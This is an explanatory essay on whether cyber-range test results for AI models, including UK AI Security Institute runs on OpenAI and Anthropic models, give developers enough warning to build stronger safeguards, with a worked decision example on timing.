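Recent tests of hacking ability show how little warning developers can get. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded, and no model had broken into the institute's much easier network until April.

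A developer that had planned to start building stronger safeguards as soon as any model beat the easier network would have had at most eight months before models beat the hardest one. If it had planned to start only when a model beat the hardest network, it would have had no warning. Eight months is enough time to introduce stricter checks on users, but not to finish an 18-month project. A developer that watched only its own models could have had even less time, because the April success came from an Anthropic model.

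The test differed from an attack on a real target: the institute turned the models' safeguards off, the simulated network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. If attacks on well-defended companies are still some way off, the April result gave more than eight months' warning of them. But the institute considers that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at that level, so a warning meant to trigger them had to come before the models were finished.

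Test results also lead to action only if a rule specifies what action to take. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its list of thresholds in February 2026, after earlier versions had not settled the exact threshold. The company still tests for hacking ability, but no result automatically requires stronger safeguards under its policy.

A test that comes too late to serve as a trigger is still evidence about when the capability will arrive. Suppose that before April a developer put the chance of arrival in its 18-to-21-month window at 1%, and that the success on the easier network raised this to 4%. With a loss of 100 and a saving of 2, the developer should have waited before the result and started the 18-month project immediately after it. If it also saw a substantial chance that the capability would arrive within those 18 months, it should have introduced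 the faster measures at the same time.
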